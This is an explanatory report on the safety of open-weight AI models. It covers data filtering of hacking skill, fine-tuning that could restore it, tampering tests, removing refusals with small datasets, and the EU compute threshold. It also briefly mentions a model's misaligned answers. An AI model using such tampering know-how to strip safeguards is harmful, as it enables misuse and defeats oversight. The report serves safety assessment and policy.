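Without filtering, the extra training added 57.2 points to K3's score. Filtering out security material reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The remaining gain may have come from better general programming and reasoning, or from security material that Moonshot missed. Either way, the result supports the suspicion that filtering works poorly for skills that grow out of general ability.

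Moonshot published the weights on November 4, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the next day. A month later, no published test seems to have measured whether fine-tuning restores the lost points. There are good reasons to expect that it would. Moonshot removed the material only from the later stages of training, so whatever K3 had learned about security before then is probably still in the weights. The task also suits RL because a program can check whether an attack works, and the model already succeeds often enough to provide a training signal. The main obstacles would be assembling the tasks and paying for RL on a model of this size.

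Extra attempts may recover some of the loss without any training. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, a fourth attempt would raise the released model's score from 81% to 89%. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the gain would be smaller.

Moonshot is best placed to settle the question because it has both versions. It could fine-tune the released version on more and more security tasks and report how many it takes to reach 90.5%. If a few dozen were enough, the removal would be a weak safeguard.

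### What developers report and what the framework asks

Few developers have reported testing what tampering could do to their models. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten language-model families released in 2025, the most downloaded from each of ten organizations. Six developers mentioned filtering or selecting data for safety, but only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported tampering tests. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages, or marking the weights so that people could trace modified copies.

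A developer may take precautions without describing them, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the models in October 2025, so the survey also doesn't cover anything newer. It included Z.AI's GLM-4.5, whose documentation mentioned none of the five kinds of safeguard. A year later, Z.AI was co-writing the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which asks for most of them:

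| Stage | What the framework asks of developers |
|---|---|
| Before training | Filter dangerous material and estimate how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards |
| Before release | Tamper with the model and test the result, give auditors full access to the weights, and compare the model with existing ones |
| Release decision | Publish the weights, restrict or stage access, or suspend the release |
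| After release | Watch modified versions on public platforms and share warnings about misuse |

Under the framework, a developer can fully release a model only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for maliciously fine-tuned versions. In the middle category, a developer might give vetted researchers access first or offer the model only through its own servers. The framework's example is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3, which security partners evaluated before Z.AI widened access and, last, published the weights.

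The framework does not specify how much fine-tuning a test should include. A model might pass a test with a hundred training steps and fail one with a thousand, so a developer could pass by choosing the shorter test. Reporting the score at several amounts of fine-tuning would make this choice harder to hide.

### Measuring a modification by computing power

Someone who modifies a model can become legally responsible for it under the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a person or company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

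A standard estimate of training compute, in basic arithmetic operations, is

compute ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7.6 billion weights, on about 18 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 8.2 × 10²³ operations, a third of which is 2.7 × 10²³.

TinyLoRA's run on GSM8K used about 90,000 answers. Allowing a generous 1,000 tokens per answer gives 90 million tokens. Writing a token takes about 2 operations per weight and training on it about 6, so the total is

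8 × 7.6 billion × 90 million ≈ 5.5 × 10¹⁸

The threshold is 50,000 times higher. The number of trained parameters doesn't appear in the calculation, because every training step runs the whole model. Computing power is therefore a poor guide to both the size of an update and its effects.

Larger modifications also fall far short of the threshold of a third of the pretraining tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used 300 million tokens to tamper with their filtered models, and would have needed about 600 times as many to reach it. Removing refusals with a hundred 500-token examples would use 50,000 tokens, while the threshold for Qwen2.5-7B is 6 trillion.

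Someone who doesn't know and can't estimate the original model's training compute uses a fixed figure instead. This is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments wanted the 10²⁵ figure updated and that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

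The guidelines date from July 18, 2025, though the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) lists guidelines on the same subject under July 18, 2026, which may be a misprint or a revision. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the guidelines are not legally binding and that most fine-tuning falls below the threshold. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that a later FAQ also takes into account how much control the modifier has over the resulting system.

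A high threshold is defensible because it spares thousands of people who adapt models for harmless purposes from legal duties, and someone who intends to build a weapon is unlikely to file documentation anyway. The European Commission (2025) also argues that an original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change systemic risk. This implies that smaller modifications are foreseeable, so the original developer should consider them when assessing the model. For open-weight models, this is a strong argument for testing fine-tuned versions before release.

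The rule works less well if people treat the compute figure as the only test. A company could remove a model's safeguards with a tiny update and sell the result, changing the systemic risk while staying far below the threshold of a third of the original compute. The guidelines call the figure indicative, so that company could still be held responsible, but the FAQ describes it as the specific condition.

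A rule based on the number of bits or trained parameters wouldn't fix this, since a 545-byte program could raise a model's GSM8K score to 72% without making the model dangerous. A better rule would depend on what the modified model does, although someone would then have to test it.

### What public weights make possible

Most of what researchers know about small updates comes from models with public weights. Morris and colleagues could train 13 parameters in Qwen2.5 because Alibaba had published the model's weights. Kulkarni and colleagues could then repeat the method and measure the starting scores themselves. Drake and Eberstadt could add and delete persona directions only because they could reach the model's activations, which ordinary paid access does not provide.

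Some checks require more than public weights. According to the framework, repeating a model's training also requires the data and code. O'Brien and colleagues had to train their own models from scratch to study filtering.

Small updates can also repair a model with little effort. Deleting a single persona direction halved one model's rate of misaligned answers, and such a direction fits in a small file. A developer could publish a repair like this within hours of finding a problem. But people who already have the model must choose to install it, whereas a provider that hosts a model can update it for everyone at once.

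Customization is a more everyday benefit. A hospital could use its own computers to adapt a model to its records, without sending patient data to another company. Speakers of a language that large developers neglect could train an adapter for it. Since adapters are small, one copy of the original model can serve many such groups.

### Risk compared with existing models

Whether to publish a model depends partly on what people can already do without it. Marginal risk is the framework's term for the danger that publishing adds, which is small if the model only repeats what cheap and accessible tools already offer. The framework recommends the most intensive testing for an open-weight model that would exceed the best closed ones, and lighter measures for one well below them.

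Moonshot makes a version of this argument. According to Maier, the company says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, so the release does not extend what AI can do in hacking. Moonshot adds that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review.

The UK's AI Security Institute found in July that two recent open-weight models performed about as well at hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). Withholding one model's weights may therefore delay wide access to a given level of skill by only a few months. That delay can still be valuable if defenders use it to fix software.

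However, a closed model with the same score is less useful to a misuser because its provider can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Other open-weight models are a better comparison, but the result depends heavily on which one a developer picks. On Moonshot's test, the released K3.1 Pro scores 4.7 points below DeepSeek V4.1-Flash but 47.7 points above K3, which Moonshot had released three months earlier. Comparing each model only with the latest rival can therefore hide the gradual rise that Wallace and colleagues warned about.

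The comparison should also use fine-tuned versions of both models. If fine-tuning restored K3.1 Pro to 90.5% and left V4.1-Flash at 85.7%, Moonshot's release would have raised the best of these open-weight scores by 4.8 points. If the same training instead raised V4.1-Flash to 95%, Moonshot's release would not have raised the best score.
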